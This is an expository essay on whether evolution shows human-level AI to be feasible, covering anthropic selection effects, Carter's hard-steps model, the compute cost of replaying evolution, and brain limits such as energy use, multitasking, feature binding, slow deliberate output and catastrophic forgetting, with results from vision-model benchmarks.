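It is therefore uncertain how much brains lack. Backpropagation is a mechanism for using errors at a network's output to improve connections deep inside it, and brains may well have that capability through some other mechanism. If they do, the absence of exact backpropagation is weak evidence about what brains can do. It is also unknown whether natural selection could never have built the matching connections that exact backpropagation requires, or whether a rougher method was good enough.

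The success of backpropagation in machines settles the second step of the inference in this case, because it shows that whatever kept the exact method out of brains was not a barrier to designing it. The difficulty came from storing each weight in a living synapse that other cells cannot read, which engineers never had to do.

The method also gives engineers a large advantage in speed. *Novelty and imitation within the brain* describes fitness as "a one-dimensional bottleneck" through which evolution channels all information about the environment. If engineers had only a single score for a network with a million weights, they would have to change the weights one at a time and run the network a million times to learn which way to adjust each one. Backpropagation finds all million directions with roughly the computation needed for two or three runs.

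It is less clear that this advantage lets engineers learn kinds of function that selection cannot. Suppose they measure error by the squared difference between the output and the right answer, averaged over very many examples. The right answers then affect the corrections only through averages of the right answer multiplied by something else, which are correlational queries. By Feldman's theorem, anything this form of training can learn in a limited number of steps, with averages of limited precision, is also evolvable in Valiant's model. Such training would face the same flat ground on a large parity function. Training that corrects the weights after each example or small group of examples falls outside the theorem, and so does the method of solving equations. Even where the theorem applies, the limit on steps is loose enough that evolution could need a million times as many and still count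 as equally capable.

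## Does the single appearance of human-level intelligence show that it is hard?

Some people have argued that engineers should be able to build human-level intelligence because it evolved. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1976 that the existing examples of intelligence should give engineers confidence, just as birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that evolution produced human intelligence without a miracle, so people can probably produce it too before long.

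Part of this is hard to dispute. Brains are made of ordinary matter, so no law of physics forbids human-level intelligence. But a design can be possible and still be extremely hard to find. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out the premises that the argument needs:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is not hard for evolution to produce.
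3. If it is not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably succeed before long.

Shulman and Bostrom accept the first premise and are willing to grant the fourth. The third depends on how good engineers are at solving problems, which we cannot learn from evolution. They add that someone optimistic enough about engineers does not need the argument, since engineers that capable could also solve problems that had been extremely hard for evolution. In a second version of the argument, the third premise is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the work of natural selection.

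Both versions need the second premise, and it is less secure than it looks.

### Every observer finds intelligence in its past

Suppose that human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life, or suppose that it takes so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10^1000 of them. In both cases, everyone who looks into the history of their own species will find that evolution produced intelligence, because the planets where it didn't have nobody to look. This kind of bias is called an observation selection effect.

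*What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, a set of slides by Shulman, compares intelligence with sonar. Bats and dolphins find their way by sonar, so we can sensibly conclude that sonar is not ridiculously hard to evolve, because otherwise we would not expect to find it on Earth. The same reasoning about intelligence is suspect, because we would find intelligence on Earth however hard it was to evolve. The observation has a probability of 1 whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, so by Bayes' rule it does not change the prior.

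Philosophers disagree about that last step. Imagine a million planets with life. If intelligence is easy to evolve, 100,000 of them produce a civilisation, and if it is hard, only one does. Someone who starts with equal confidence in the two hypotheses can reason in either of two ways:

- Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the set of observers who exist, such as all evolved intelligent beings. All of them find intelligence in their past on either hypothesis, so the odds stay equal.
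- The self-indication assumption adds that your own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. If civilisations are about the same size, the odds become 100,000 to 1 that intelligence is easy.

The second method shifts the odds so far against intelligence evolving on only one planet in 10^1000 that no realistic evidence could reverse the shift. But it does not favour the easiest possible evolution, because if intelligence arose quickly everywhere, few observers would live on a planet as old as ours and see no sign of intelligence elsewhere.

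Shulman and Bostrom note that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from an argument that uses almost no biology. Another strange result of the self-indication assumption is that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. People who reject the assumption for such reasons need evidence undistorted by the selection effect.

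### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Our existence guarantees only that intelligence evolved among our own ancestors. Evidence from convergent evolution, the independent appearance of similar traits in separate lineages, therefore avoids much of the selection bias.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe it as a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles have, and they use tools and communicate by sight. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and those of elephants about 100 million years ago. One of Shulman and Bostrom's examples is Betty, a crow whose hook turned out to be weaker evidence of insight than people once thought. Cuttlefish, relatives of octopuses, can also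 remember the circumstances in which they learned something, according to *Time in mind*, a 2026 review of research on memory and time perception.

Suppose that a planet like ours has a 50% chance of producing a lineage as intelligent as the octopus's if that level of intelligence is easy to evolve, and a 0.1% chance if it is hard. Someone who initially thought "easy" and "hard" equally likely should consider "easy" 500 times as likely after finding octopuses. Finding the same abilities in an ancestor of ours would not change the odds if people could not have evolved without them.

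These figures assume that octopuses and people did not inherit the difficult part from a common ancestor. Biologists have argued for decades about whether birds and mammals did.

### Did birds and mammals evolve their circuits separately?

Mammals do much of their complex thinking with the neocortex, a layered sheet on the outside of the brain. Birds have no neocortex, yet according to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* (2025), crows and parrots perform about as well as chimpanzees, even though their brains weigh 1 to 25 grams and a chimpanzee's weighs around 400. Both the neocortex and the regions that birds use instead develop from the pallium, a part of the embryonic brain that all vertebrates share.

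In both birds and mammals, sensory information passes through a similar chain of neurons in the pallium. One population receives the signals, a second combines them and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) recounts that the neuroscientist Harvey Karten concluded from this similarity that birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from a common ancestor. The anatomist Luis Puelles later compared embryos and found that the neocortex and its supposed counterpart in birds grow from different areas of the pallium, and he concluded that the two had evolved independently.

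*Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* added new evidence for Puelles's side in 2025. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues injected chick embryos at three stages with a substance that labels newly formed cells, to find out when each part of the circuit develops. The neurons that receive signals from the senses form first in the bird region most often compared with the neocortex, but in mice other neurons form before them. They also compared which genes were active in individual cells, and found that the neurons that excite others had diverged widely between chick and mouse, while those that inhibit others had stayed much the same. They concluded that the circuits had probably evolved separately and become similar because they do similar work.

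This conclusion depends on the assumption that inherited circuits keep developing in the same way, and there is some reason to be cautious about that. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* reports that two bird regions from different parts of the pallium become much more alike in their active genes late in development, so where a neuron originates does not always determine what it becomes. It also reports that neurons in another bird region resemble those in the deep layers of the neocortex. Geckos don't fit a simple account either, since Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found that one gecko circuit forms in the mammalian order and another in the bird order.

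By 2026, *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL*, a study of vision in birds, had summarised recent work as showing that most inhibitory neuron types are shared while the excitatory ones have diverged. But *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* still described a long-standing debate over which parts of the pallium correspond across vertebrates.

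In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of Rueda-Alaña's co-authors, compared the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. Birds and bats evolved wings separately, but both from front legs inherited from a common ancestor. Birds and mammals may likewise have built separate circuits from an inherited pallium and inherited inhibitory neurons. If so, the circuits cannot have needed extraordinary luck, though the inherited parts still might have.

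### What the clever animals leave open

Octopuses are a better test than birds because their common ancestor with us had so little brain. But that ancestor did have neurons. Shulman and Bostrom think nervous systems evolved only once, so evolving them could have been arbitrarily hard. Some less visible feature of that ancestor may also have made intelligence possible later. Something similar happened with eyes. People, octopuses and flies have very different eyes, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins from one family and some of the same controlling genes, which their common ancestor already had.

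Luck of this kind matters to an engineer only if it concerns something a machine also needs. A machine does not need living neurons, but it might need some property of them that nobody has recognised. Computer models of single neurons predict their behaviour quite well, which is mildly reassuring, though Shulman and Bostrom warn that the models could miss something important.

A crow's brain may work in a way that evolution could not easily have extended to human-level intelligence, much as a chess program's methods do not extend to other kinds of thought. Only humans have reached that level, which looks like evidence that it is hard to reach even from intelligence like a crow's.

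The single appearance of human-level intelligence is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because the first species to reach that level may prevent a second from doing so. People have spread over the whole planet and caused mass extinctions, and no other human species survives. If technological species usually do this, nearly all of them will be alone on their planet, even where a second would have evolved easily. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, call this "pulling up the ladder", a phrase they take from earlier work. They suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once among our close relatives, though biologists still debate whether our species drove the Neanderthals to extinction.

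This can't explain why nobody crossed the gap before us. The timing of our arrival is therefore a separate piece of evidence.

### Carter's argument from timing

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that people had appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. He could see no connection between the speed of evolution and the lifetime of a star, so it would be a coincidence if the average time intelligence needs to evolve were also about ten billion years. If it were far shorter, we should have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that it was probably far longer, and that intelligence therefore never evolves on most planets. On the few where it does, it has to evolve before the star makes the planet uninhabitable, so observers there find that their evolution took roughly as long as the star's life.

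Carter attributed the difficulty to a small number of hard steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) he defined a hard step as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time". A single hard step is twice as likely to happen in two billion years as in one. Two that must happen in order are four times as likely, and n of them are 2ⁿ times as likely. The more steps there are, the closer successes tend to come to the end of the habitable period.

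Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives a simple formula for the average timing on the planets where all n steps occur. If the planet stays habitable for a time H, then:

average time of step m = m × H / (n + 1)

The steps are evenly spaced on average, and the time left after the last one is about as long as the gap between two consecutive steps. By more recent estimates, the Earth will remain habitable for only about another billion years, so we have arrived about 80% of the way through its habitable period. The table shows what the model implies for different values of n, the number of steps. The last column is 0.8 to the power of n.

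| Hard steps | Average arrival, as a share of the habitable period | Chance of arriving by the 80% point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% |
| 7 | 88% | 21% |
| 20 | 95% | 1% |
| 100 | 99% | 2 in 10 billion |

Our arrival fits a handful of hard steps well, but not a hundred. The model also makes it unlikely that many of them happened recently. If there were seven, and the last was the arrival of people, the other six would be scattered at random over the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of those six fell in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees would be about 0.8%. Shulman and Bostrom similarly conclude that at most one hard step separates us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees.

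One step could still be enormously hard, and we can't tell from the timing how hard it was. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with an example about picking locks. Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In one successful attempt, the times were about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks were clearly faster, but the other three took similar times, because an attempt succeeds only when each of them happens to open quickly. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would open in about a quarter of an hour in the attempts that succeed.

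The model can also overlook an unlikely step if its outcome is settled quickly. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nearly every planet soon evolves some kind of nervous system, but that most kinds keep better ones from evolving and can't develop into a human-level mind themselves. Human-level intelligence would then be rare, but its timing would look ordinary on the planets where it did evolve.

### Was the Earth slow to become habitable?

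Carter rejected the possibility that intelligence evolves easily because he could not think of anything that would have delayed it. Mills and colleagues reply that geologists can identify such causes, and that humans evolved late because the Earth was not habitable for them earlier. For about the first half of the Earth's history, the air contained almost no oxygen. To live somewhere permanently, people need at least 53 to 59% of the present level, which the atmosphere has reliably provided only for about the last 400 million years, or 9% of the Earth's history. An open fire needs nearly 88% of the present level.

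Mills and colleagues consider five popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, the kind of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each is usually considered improbable because it seems to have happened only once, but other lineages may have taken the same step and died out, or the first to take it may have prevented others from following. Algae and plants, for example, capture light with structures that descend from bacteria living inside an ancient cell, and this merger long seemed unique. Biologists then recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing only 90 to 140 million years ago. If its three known photosynthetic species had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody today would know that such a merger had happened twice.

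Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Hanson (2025), in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, accepts that any particular step could have been waiting for the right conditions, but he objects that Mills and colleagues leave the even spacing of the steps unexplained. The intervals between their five candidates average 0.84 billion years, which is about as long as the Earth has left. The hard-steps model predicts this match, but it would be a coincidence if the steps were only delayed by conditions. Hanson also thinks that the absence of visible civilisations means some step towards one must be very improbable, although that step could lie in our future.

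The two views can be combined. Watson adds waiting periods to the model, during which the next step cannot happen because the planet is still changing. If H is 5.7 billion years and people arrived 80% of the way through, the original formula gives four hard steps. With 1.5 billion years of waiting, the best fit falls to two or three. The hard steps he proposes are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells and the combination of traits that separates people from other animals. Astronomers may be able to test this. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis is a hard step, they should find almost no planets with oxygen-rich air produced by life, but if there are no hard steps, such planets should be common among those that are old enough.

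A lack of oxygen seems a good explanation for why there were no people two billion years ago, but a poor one for their absence over most of the last 400 million years. Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have evolved at any time in the last 500 million years. Suppose such a species had the same chance of appearing in every million years once there was enough oxygen. If the average wait were 10 million years, the chance of waiting at least 400 million years would be about 4 in a billion billion. If the average were 400 million years, the chance would be 37%. A constant chance is unrealistic, since large brains had to evolve from smaller ones, but the long wait is still some evidence that human-level intelligence is not very easy to evolve. Because of the selection effect, we cannot tell from it whether the average wait is 400 million years or 400 trillion.

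Most of the uncertainty about hard steps doesn't matter for engineering, because building a thinking machine doesn't require reinventing photosynthesis or the complex cell. A hard step in the evolution of early neurons, or between apes and people, could matter, but even then engineers have working brains to study.

### The cost of replaying evolution

The second version of the argument is that if evolution found human-level intelligence by trial and error, a fast enough computer could repeat the search. This version does not require guessing how ingenious engineers are. Shulman and Bostrom used the number of neurons available to evolution to estimate how fast the computer would have to be.

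About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, around 100,000, that makes 10^24 neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to allow for all other animals. They then assumed that a computer would simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, running a billion times faster than life. Simulating a neuron takes from a few operations per second in very abstract models to about 10 billion in the most detailed ones. They concluded that the computer would need to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second.

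The lower figure, 10^31, seems to be a mistake. Simulating a billion years of activity in 10^25 neurons within one year, at one operation per neuron per simulated second, would take 10^34 operations per second. The higher number strengthens their conclusion that a century of progress in computer hardware would not be enough. The fastest computer of the time performed 10^16 operations per second, and they assumed a tenfold improvement every 6.7 years. At that rate, computers would just about reach 10^31 in a century but fall well short of 10^34.

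These figures are rates, whereas people usually measure the training of an artificial network by its total number of operations. A year has about 30 million seconds, so the published range implies 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 operations for the whole replay. Developers seldom reveal the totals for their leading models, but 10^27 is a reasonable rough figure for the largest training runs by 2026, or about 10^20 operations per second over 100 days. Even at the low end of the range, the replay would need about 300 billion times as many operations in total and 100 billion times as many per second. If the training figure were a thousand times too low, those ratios would still be about 300 million and 100 million.

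This makes a full replay of evolution hopeless for now, but another route to human-level intelligence might need far less computation. Natural selection acted largely on traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring. Engineers can select for intelligence alone and test each candidate on short, abstract problems instead of simulating its whole life. Shulman and Bostrom say that such savings could reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or even 10^25, and that they have no good way to tell which. Engineers also don't have to use trial and error. Backpropagation is a different kind of search, and the computation it needs can't be estimated from the neuron count.

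The estimate could also be too low. It leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and their surroundings, which already existed for evolution. It also assumes that one replay would be enough. If intelligence evolves on only one in a million planets with life, engineers who copied evolution would have to run the whole history about a million times to expect one success.

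## Which limits of brains would bind any mind?

Brains work slowly, run on little energy and lose what they know when they die. Some of these limits come from living tissue, or from the way animals feed and give birth, and engineers can avoid those. Others may come from the tasks a mind performs, in which case every mind would have them.

One way to test whether a limit of brains is a design barrier, meaning one that binds every builder, is to give similar work to a machine made of a different material. A design barrier must appear in the machine too. Suppose a limit has a 20% chance of being a design barrier, and any other kind of limit would have a 30% chance of appearing in the machine. If the limit appears, the chance that it is a design barrier rises to about 45%. If the machine does the same work without the limit, that chance falls to zero.

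The test is weaker when the machine imitates a brain. Solé and Seoane attribute the similarities between brains and computers partly to constraints that both face, and partly to engineers who borrowed ideas from neurobiology. A machine that copies a brain's design can also copy its limits. If a close imitation had an 80% chance of showing a limit even when that limit doesn't bind every mind, finding it there would raise the probability that it does only from 0.2 to 0.24.

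### Energy, speed and the size of a head

The human brain uses 20% of the body's energy, which leaves less for other organs. The brain, heart, gut, kidneys and liver together use 70% of the energy a resting body needs. Bostrom and colleagues mention that bats hunting in uncluttered places, where flight needs a lot of energy but little thought, have relatively small brains.

The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, while a single high-end AI chip draws about 1,000. Machines also need energy, but a data centre can use as much electricity as its owners can buy.

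Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which the physicist Rolf Landauer calculated in 1961. At that minimum, the brain's 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10^21 bits per second at body temperature. Its synapses pass on roughly 10^14 to 10^15 signals per second. A signal is not the same as an erased bit, but a gap of several million times suggests that the brain's energy limit comes more from the difficulty of feeding an animal than from the physics of computation.

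Nerve signals are also slow. The fastest fibres carry them at about 100 metres per second, so crossing a 15-centimetre brain takes 1.5 milliseconds. A signal in an optical fibre crosses a 300-metre-wide data centre in a thousandth of that time. The speed of light limits any mind, but it becomes a problem only at a much larger size. If two halves of a mind were on opposite sides of the Earth, a signal between them would take about a tenth of a second.

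Childbirth helps limit the size of human brains, a constraint that computers don't have. Walking upright restricts the width of the birth canal, and so the size of a baby's head. More of the brain's growth could take place after birth, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that growing up slowly was much riskier for our ancestors than it is now.

Wiring is a material limit on both brains and machines, because connections take up space in a chip as they do in a skull. Solé and Seoane describe Rent's rule, a pattern found in both brains and computer chips. The number of connections leaving a block of components grows as a fixed power of the number of components inside it. If the power were 0.75, a block with 16 times as many components would have only 8 times as many outside connections, because most links stay local. Engineers found this rule in their own circuits rather than copying it from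 brains, so it is better evidence of a shared constraint than a resemblance between brains and neural networks would be. But the rule concerns how a mind is laid out in space, and it does not obviously make any capability unattainable.

### Knowledge that cannot leave its brain

In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, contrasted two ways of building a machine that learns. In a digital computer, the weights are numbers that work equally well on any machine running the same program. If the hardware breaks, engineers can load them onto another machine. Hinton called the alternative mortal computation, in which each device has slightly irregular analog hardware and learns weights that suit those irregularities. Those weights would be useless in any other device, so what the device has learned is lost when its hardware fails.

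Brains are mortal in this sense, because even a complete list of one person's synapse strengths would not help adjust another person's brain, which has different neurons with different connections.

Exact copies of a digital network can also pool what they learn. Suppose engineers train 1,000 copies of a network for a day, each on different material. If they keep averaging the changes to the copies' weights, each copy ends the day with something close to 1,000 days of experience. They have to average often, because weights that have drifted far apart do not average well.

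Engineers can copy what a network has learned, so the lack of such copying in nature does not point to a design barrier. Any builder may still face a trade-off, however. Digital hardware uses energy to make every device behave identically. Hinton thought mortal machines, whose learned knowledge is tied to their particular hardware, were worth building because they could use far less energy. But their builders would face the brain's copying problem again, even with no living tissue involved.

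### Why it is hard to do two things at once

A skilled typist can copy a printed page while repeating words heard through headphones, but reading aloud while taking dictation is much harder. Musslick and Cohen (2021), in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, favour the explanation that tasks interfere when they share internal representations, which are patterns of activity that stand for things such as a colour or a word. Copying a page runs from the eye to the hand and repeating speech runs from the ear to the voice, so these tasks share few representations. Reading aloud and taking dictation both need the sounds and spellings of words. Psychologists have often explained such limits differently, by a central mechanism that can handle only one demanding task at a time.

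Petri, Musslick and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation in *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2017). They described each task as a link from a kind of input to a kind of response. Three of the tasks below come from Musslick and Cohen's main example, and tapping is an addition.

| Task | Input | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Name the colour of the ink | Colour | Voice |
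| Read the word aloud | Word | Voice |
| Signal the word by hand | Word | Hand |
| Tap along to a beat | Sound | Foot |

Two tasks conflict if they share an input or a response. Naming the colour conflicts with reading aloud because both need the voice. Reading aloud conflicts with signalling because both need the representation of words, and a person might want to read one word while signalling another.

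Two tasks also conflict if a third task connects the input of one to the response of the other. For example, naming the colour and signalling the word share neither an input nor a response, but reading aloud connects words to the voice. When a network activates a word to signal it, the activity also spreads to the voice and competes with the name of the colour.

Tapping conflicts with no other task, but the other three all conflict with one another, so the network can run at most two tasks at once, tapping and one of the others. If the network learns a second representation of words and uses it only for signalling, the only remaining conflict is between naming the colour and reading aloud, and three tasks can run at once. However, the network then has to learn to recognise words twice.

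Petri and colleagues checked the method on 480 small artificial networks, each trained on between 4 and 30 tasks. They activated several tasks at once and recorded the largest number that a network could perform with over 90% accuracy. That number almost perfectly matched the size of the largest conflict-free set of tasks. However, they had fixed some of the weights so that tasks with the same input would share a representation. The experiment therefore confirms that sharing limits how many tasks a network can perform at once, but it cannot show that a network would develop shared representations without those fixed weights.

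Other work suggests that networks would usually share representations between tasks. A network that can already read words aloud needs only a new connection from its representation of words to the hand to signal them, which takes much less training than a new representation. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) cites evidence that sharing also helps networks to generalise from one task to another, and that learning tends to produce shared representations when tasks have a common structure. People also seem to start out sharing representations. With enough practice at doing two tasks together, they can reduce or even eliminate the delay that one causes in the other, and Musslick and Cohen think this happens because the brain gradually separates the representations.

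A larger network helps less than one might expect. In the calculations of Petri and colleagues, the largest set of tasks that don't conflict grows in proportion to the network. But the situation usually determines which tasks are worth doing, and for tasks picked at random, the number that can run together grows much more slowly. In *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking*, Alon, Cohen and colleagues (2016) proved that multitasking trades off against the average number of connections whatever the architecture, although sparse networks with a random-like layout still do fairly well.

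The theorem covers every architecture, but only for networks that hold one pattern of activity at a time. A digital computer can avoid the trade-off between learning faster through sharing and running tasks in parallel, though doing so takes extra computation. It stores weights separately from activity, so it can apply the same weights to hundreds of different inputs at once and keep the results apart, as a company's language model does when it answers many users at the same time. A brain cannot do this because its synapses both hold its knowledge and carry its current activity. The trade-off would probably return in a mortal machine of the kind Hinton described.

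### Red squares and green circles

Sharing representations causes a similar difficulty in vision. Suppose a brain has separate groups of neurons for red, green, squares and circles. A red square beside a green circle activates all four groups, and so does a green square beside a red circle. Working out which colour belongs to which shape is called the binding problem.

A brain could avoid mixing up the features of different objects by having separate neurons for every combination of features. With 10 colours, 10 shapes and 10 textures, that would take 1,000 groups of neurons instead of the 30 needed for one group per feature, and anything the brain learned about red squares wouldn't carry over to red circles. People mostly use the same neurons for a feature whichever object has it, and attend to one object at a time. When they have to answer too quickly to do that, they sometimes report a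 red square when the red and the square shape belonged to different objects.

*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested whether artificial systems make the same mistakes, using four models that accept both images and text: GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. In the easy task, the models had to find a green circle among red ones, and they were always right, even with 50 red circles. In the hard task, they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so neither colour nor shape alone identified it. They were right about 90% of the time with five objects and did much worse with more.

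Counting showed a similar pattern. The models were accurate up to about five objects, but their accuracy dropped sharply from six onward. When people have no time to count one by one, their limit is four to six objects.

The models counted better when every object had its own colour and shape, which leaves less room for confusion. Another possible explanation for their miscounting, that captions on the internet seldom state exactly how many objects a picture contains, would not readily explain this. The models also made more mistakes when describing scenes where many objects shared a feature with others. In a puzzle with three pairs of shapes, GPT-4v listed all the features correctly 85% of the time when the pairs were in one picture and 100% of the time when each pair had its own picture. Claude Sonnet 3.5 got everything right either way, so even in 2024 the limit did not affect every model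 equally.

The resemblance to hurried people is good evidence that the confusion comes from the shared code and not from neurons. But people largely overcome the confusion when they have time to look, so the resemblance does not show that it is unavoidable in a machine.

### What the models of 2026 can do

By the middle of 2026, the best models could do the search task. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, asked models to find a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were right 98% of the time.

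Wick also counted the tokens, or pieces of text, that each model produced while reasoning. When colour alone was enough to find the target, GPT-5.5 used about the same number however many letters there were. When it had to combine colour and shape and a target was present, it used about five more tokens for each extra letter, which looks like a search through the letters one by one. People also take longer with each extra letter, but they take longest to confirm that there is no target, while GPT-5.5's token count grew faster when there was one. Claude Opus 4.8 typically used only about five tokens in total, so it may not have searched one by one, or it may have done so inside the network without writing out the steps.

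Experiments on smaller models show more directly that looking at one object at a time can solve the problem. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that such models keep objects apart by something like an index of their positions, and traced binding errors to failures of that index. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, then trained two versions of a model to count between 6 and 10 objects. One answered directly, and the other first gave the coordinates of each object in turn. On images with 11 to 15 objects, the first version's accuracy fell to zero, while the second continued to do well. In another model that points in this way, the researchers replaced the internal attention for one object with the attention for another. This changed where the model pointed, which shows that the attention was part of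 how it found the objects.

Models differ widely in how far they can count. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest number of dots that each of nine models could count exactly at least 80% of the time: 3 for Grok 4.20, 20 for Claude Sonnet 5, and 150 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. So a limit near five does not apply to all machines that see. Jia and colleagues also let the models place numbered tags on the objects. The tags seldom helped, and they made counts worse for models that could not place them accurately. Models apparently need training in looking at objects one by one, and giving them a tool for it is not enough.

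Some errors that look like failures of vision happen after the model has identified everything in the scene correctly. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, showed GPT-6.1 a scene with 173 shapes. It listed all 173 correctly, but in the same response gave totals that added up to 188. GPT-6.1 produced a perfect list for 20 of 50 such scenes, and gave wrong totals for 19 of those 20. A few lines of code that count the list's entries would remove this kind of error.

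Models still do very badly on some visual tasks. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (June 2026) describes artificial vision systems as markedly worse at binding than the brain, especially in cluttered scenes. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) used 17 kinds of task that require looking back at an image many times, such as following a tangled rope. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of the items and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while people averaged 96.1%. Systems that could write and run their own image-processing code solved between 24.7% and 50.6%.

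*PhysCount* (Lu, Lv et al., October 2026) tested 40 models on scenes with objects that appeared in mirrors or behind glass. Each scene came with a group of questions, such as how many cats were visible and how many there really were. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered every question correctly in 13.4% of the groups, compared with 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 96% for people.

These serious weaknesses cannot be limits on every mind, because people do not have them. People and machines do share a narrower limit. A system that uses one set of features for many objects has to keep the objects apart, whether by taking them in turn, tracking their positions or learning separate codes. Each method takes time or resources, but the best models can use enough of them to search and count well beyond what a person can do at a glance.

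### Ten bits per second

If people can do only one demanding thing at a time, their output should be modest. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister surveyed activities as different as typing, perception and memory, and found that information typically flows through each at about 10 bits per second, according to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026). One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

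Typing shows how the estimate works. A fast typist produces about 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information to a reader who knows the preceding text, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

The estimate counts only differences that change the outcome of the task. In typing, pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder does not, because the text stays the same. On a piano, pressing harder changes the music, so the same finger movement would carry more information. The figure therefore depends on how the researcher defines the task. The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski objected in 2025 that the estimate also leaves out most of the work of controlling a moving body, which people do without thinking. Their objection seems right for any claim about how much the whole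 brain processes, but it is weaker against the narrower claim that people make deliberate choices slowly.

Machines doing similar work are not subject to this limit. A language model that writes 50 words a second, or about 250 characters, produces about 250 bits per second by the same estimate, and a company can run thousands of copies. The difference is even greater for passing on knowledge. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 16 trillion bits. A person dictating them at 10 bits per second would need about 50,000 years, while a data link carrying 100 billion bits per second would transfer them in less than three minutes.

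It is less clear that people could escape the limit by connecting their brains to computers. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* warns that recording from more neurons may not make a brain form its next decision any faster.

### Learning without forgetting

A mind that keeps learning has to add new knowledge without ruining what it already has. In 1989 the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen trained a small artificial neural network on addition problems involving 1. Once it got them all right, they trained it on problems involving 2. After one round of the new problems, it could no longer answer the old ones correctly. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

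A network with two weights is enough to show why it happens. Its output is the first input times the first weight, plus the second input times the second weight. Both weights start at 0:

1. The first lesson is that inputs of 1 and 1 should give 2. Training raises both weights equally, until each is 1.
2. The second lesson is that inputs of 1 and 0 should give 3. The second weight has no effect on this answer, so training raises only the first weight, to 3.
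3. The network now answers 4 to the first lesson instead of 2.

The network has room for both lessons, since weights of 3 and −1 would get both right. Training on the two lessons together would find those weights, but training on the second alone does not, because it doesn't measure the damage to the first. Forgetting is therefore another drawback of sharing weights, though lessons that used different weights could not have helped each other either.

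People forget things too, but learning Spanish does not make them forget arithmetic. A widely held theory is that the brain's hippocampus stores new events quickly and replays them later, often during sleep. The cortex then learns slowly from a mix of these replays and older memories. Engineers do something similar when they mix old examples into new training data.

Replay can require a lot of computation. If a network learns 1,000 tasks one after another and repeats all the earlier ones each time, it will go through about 500,000 rounds of training instead of 1,000. If repeating 1% of the old material were enough, the total would be about 6,000. Engineers can also protect the weights that matter most for old tasks, or add new weights for new tasks. But protected weights can't adapt as much to new tasks, and using separate weights loses some of the benefit of sharing them between tasks.

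These methods have improved. In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a language model new facts, then tested it on general questions it could previously answer. Ordinary training reduced its score by 89%. When they changed only a small number of memory entries that the model used much more for the new facts than for other text, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts about as well.

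The developers of the leading models still seem mostly to work around the problem in 2026. As far as they have disclosed, they train a network, fix its weights and release it, then train a new version some months later. In the meantime, the model can use new information from the text it is given, or from notes and files it can look up. This works well for facts, but it is probably a poorer substitute for the learning that makes a person good at a job over several years.

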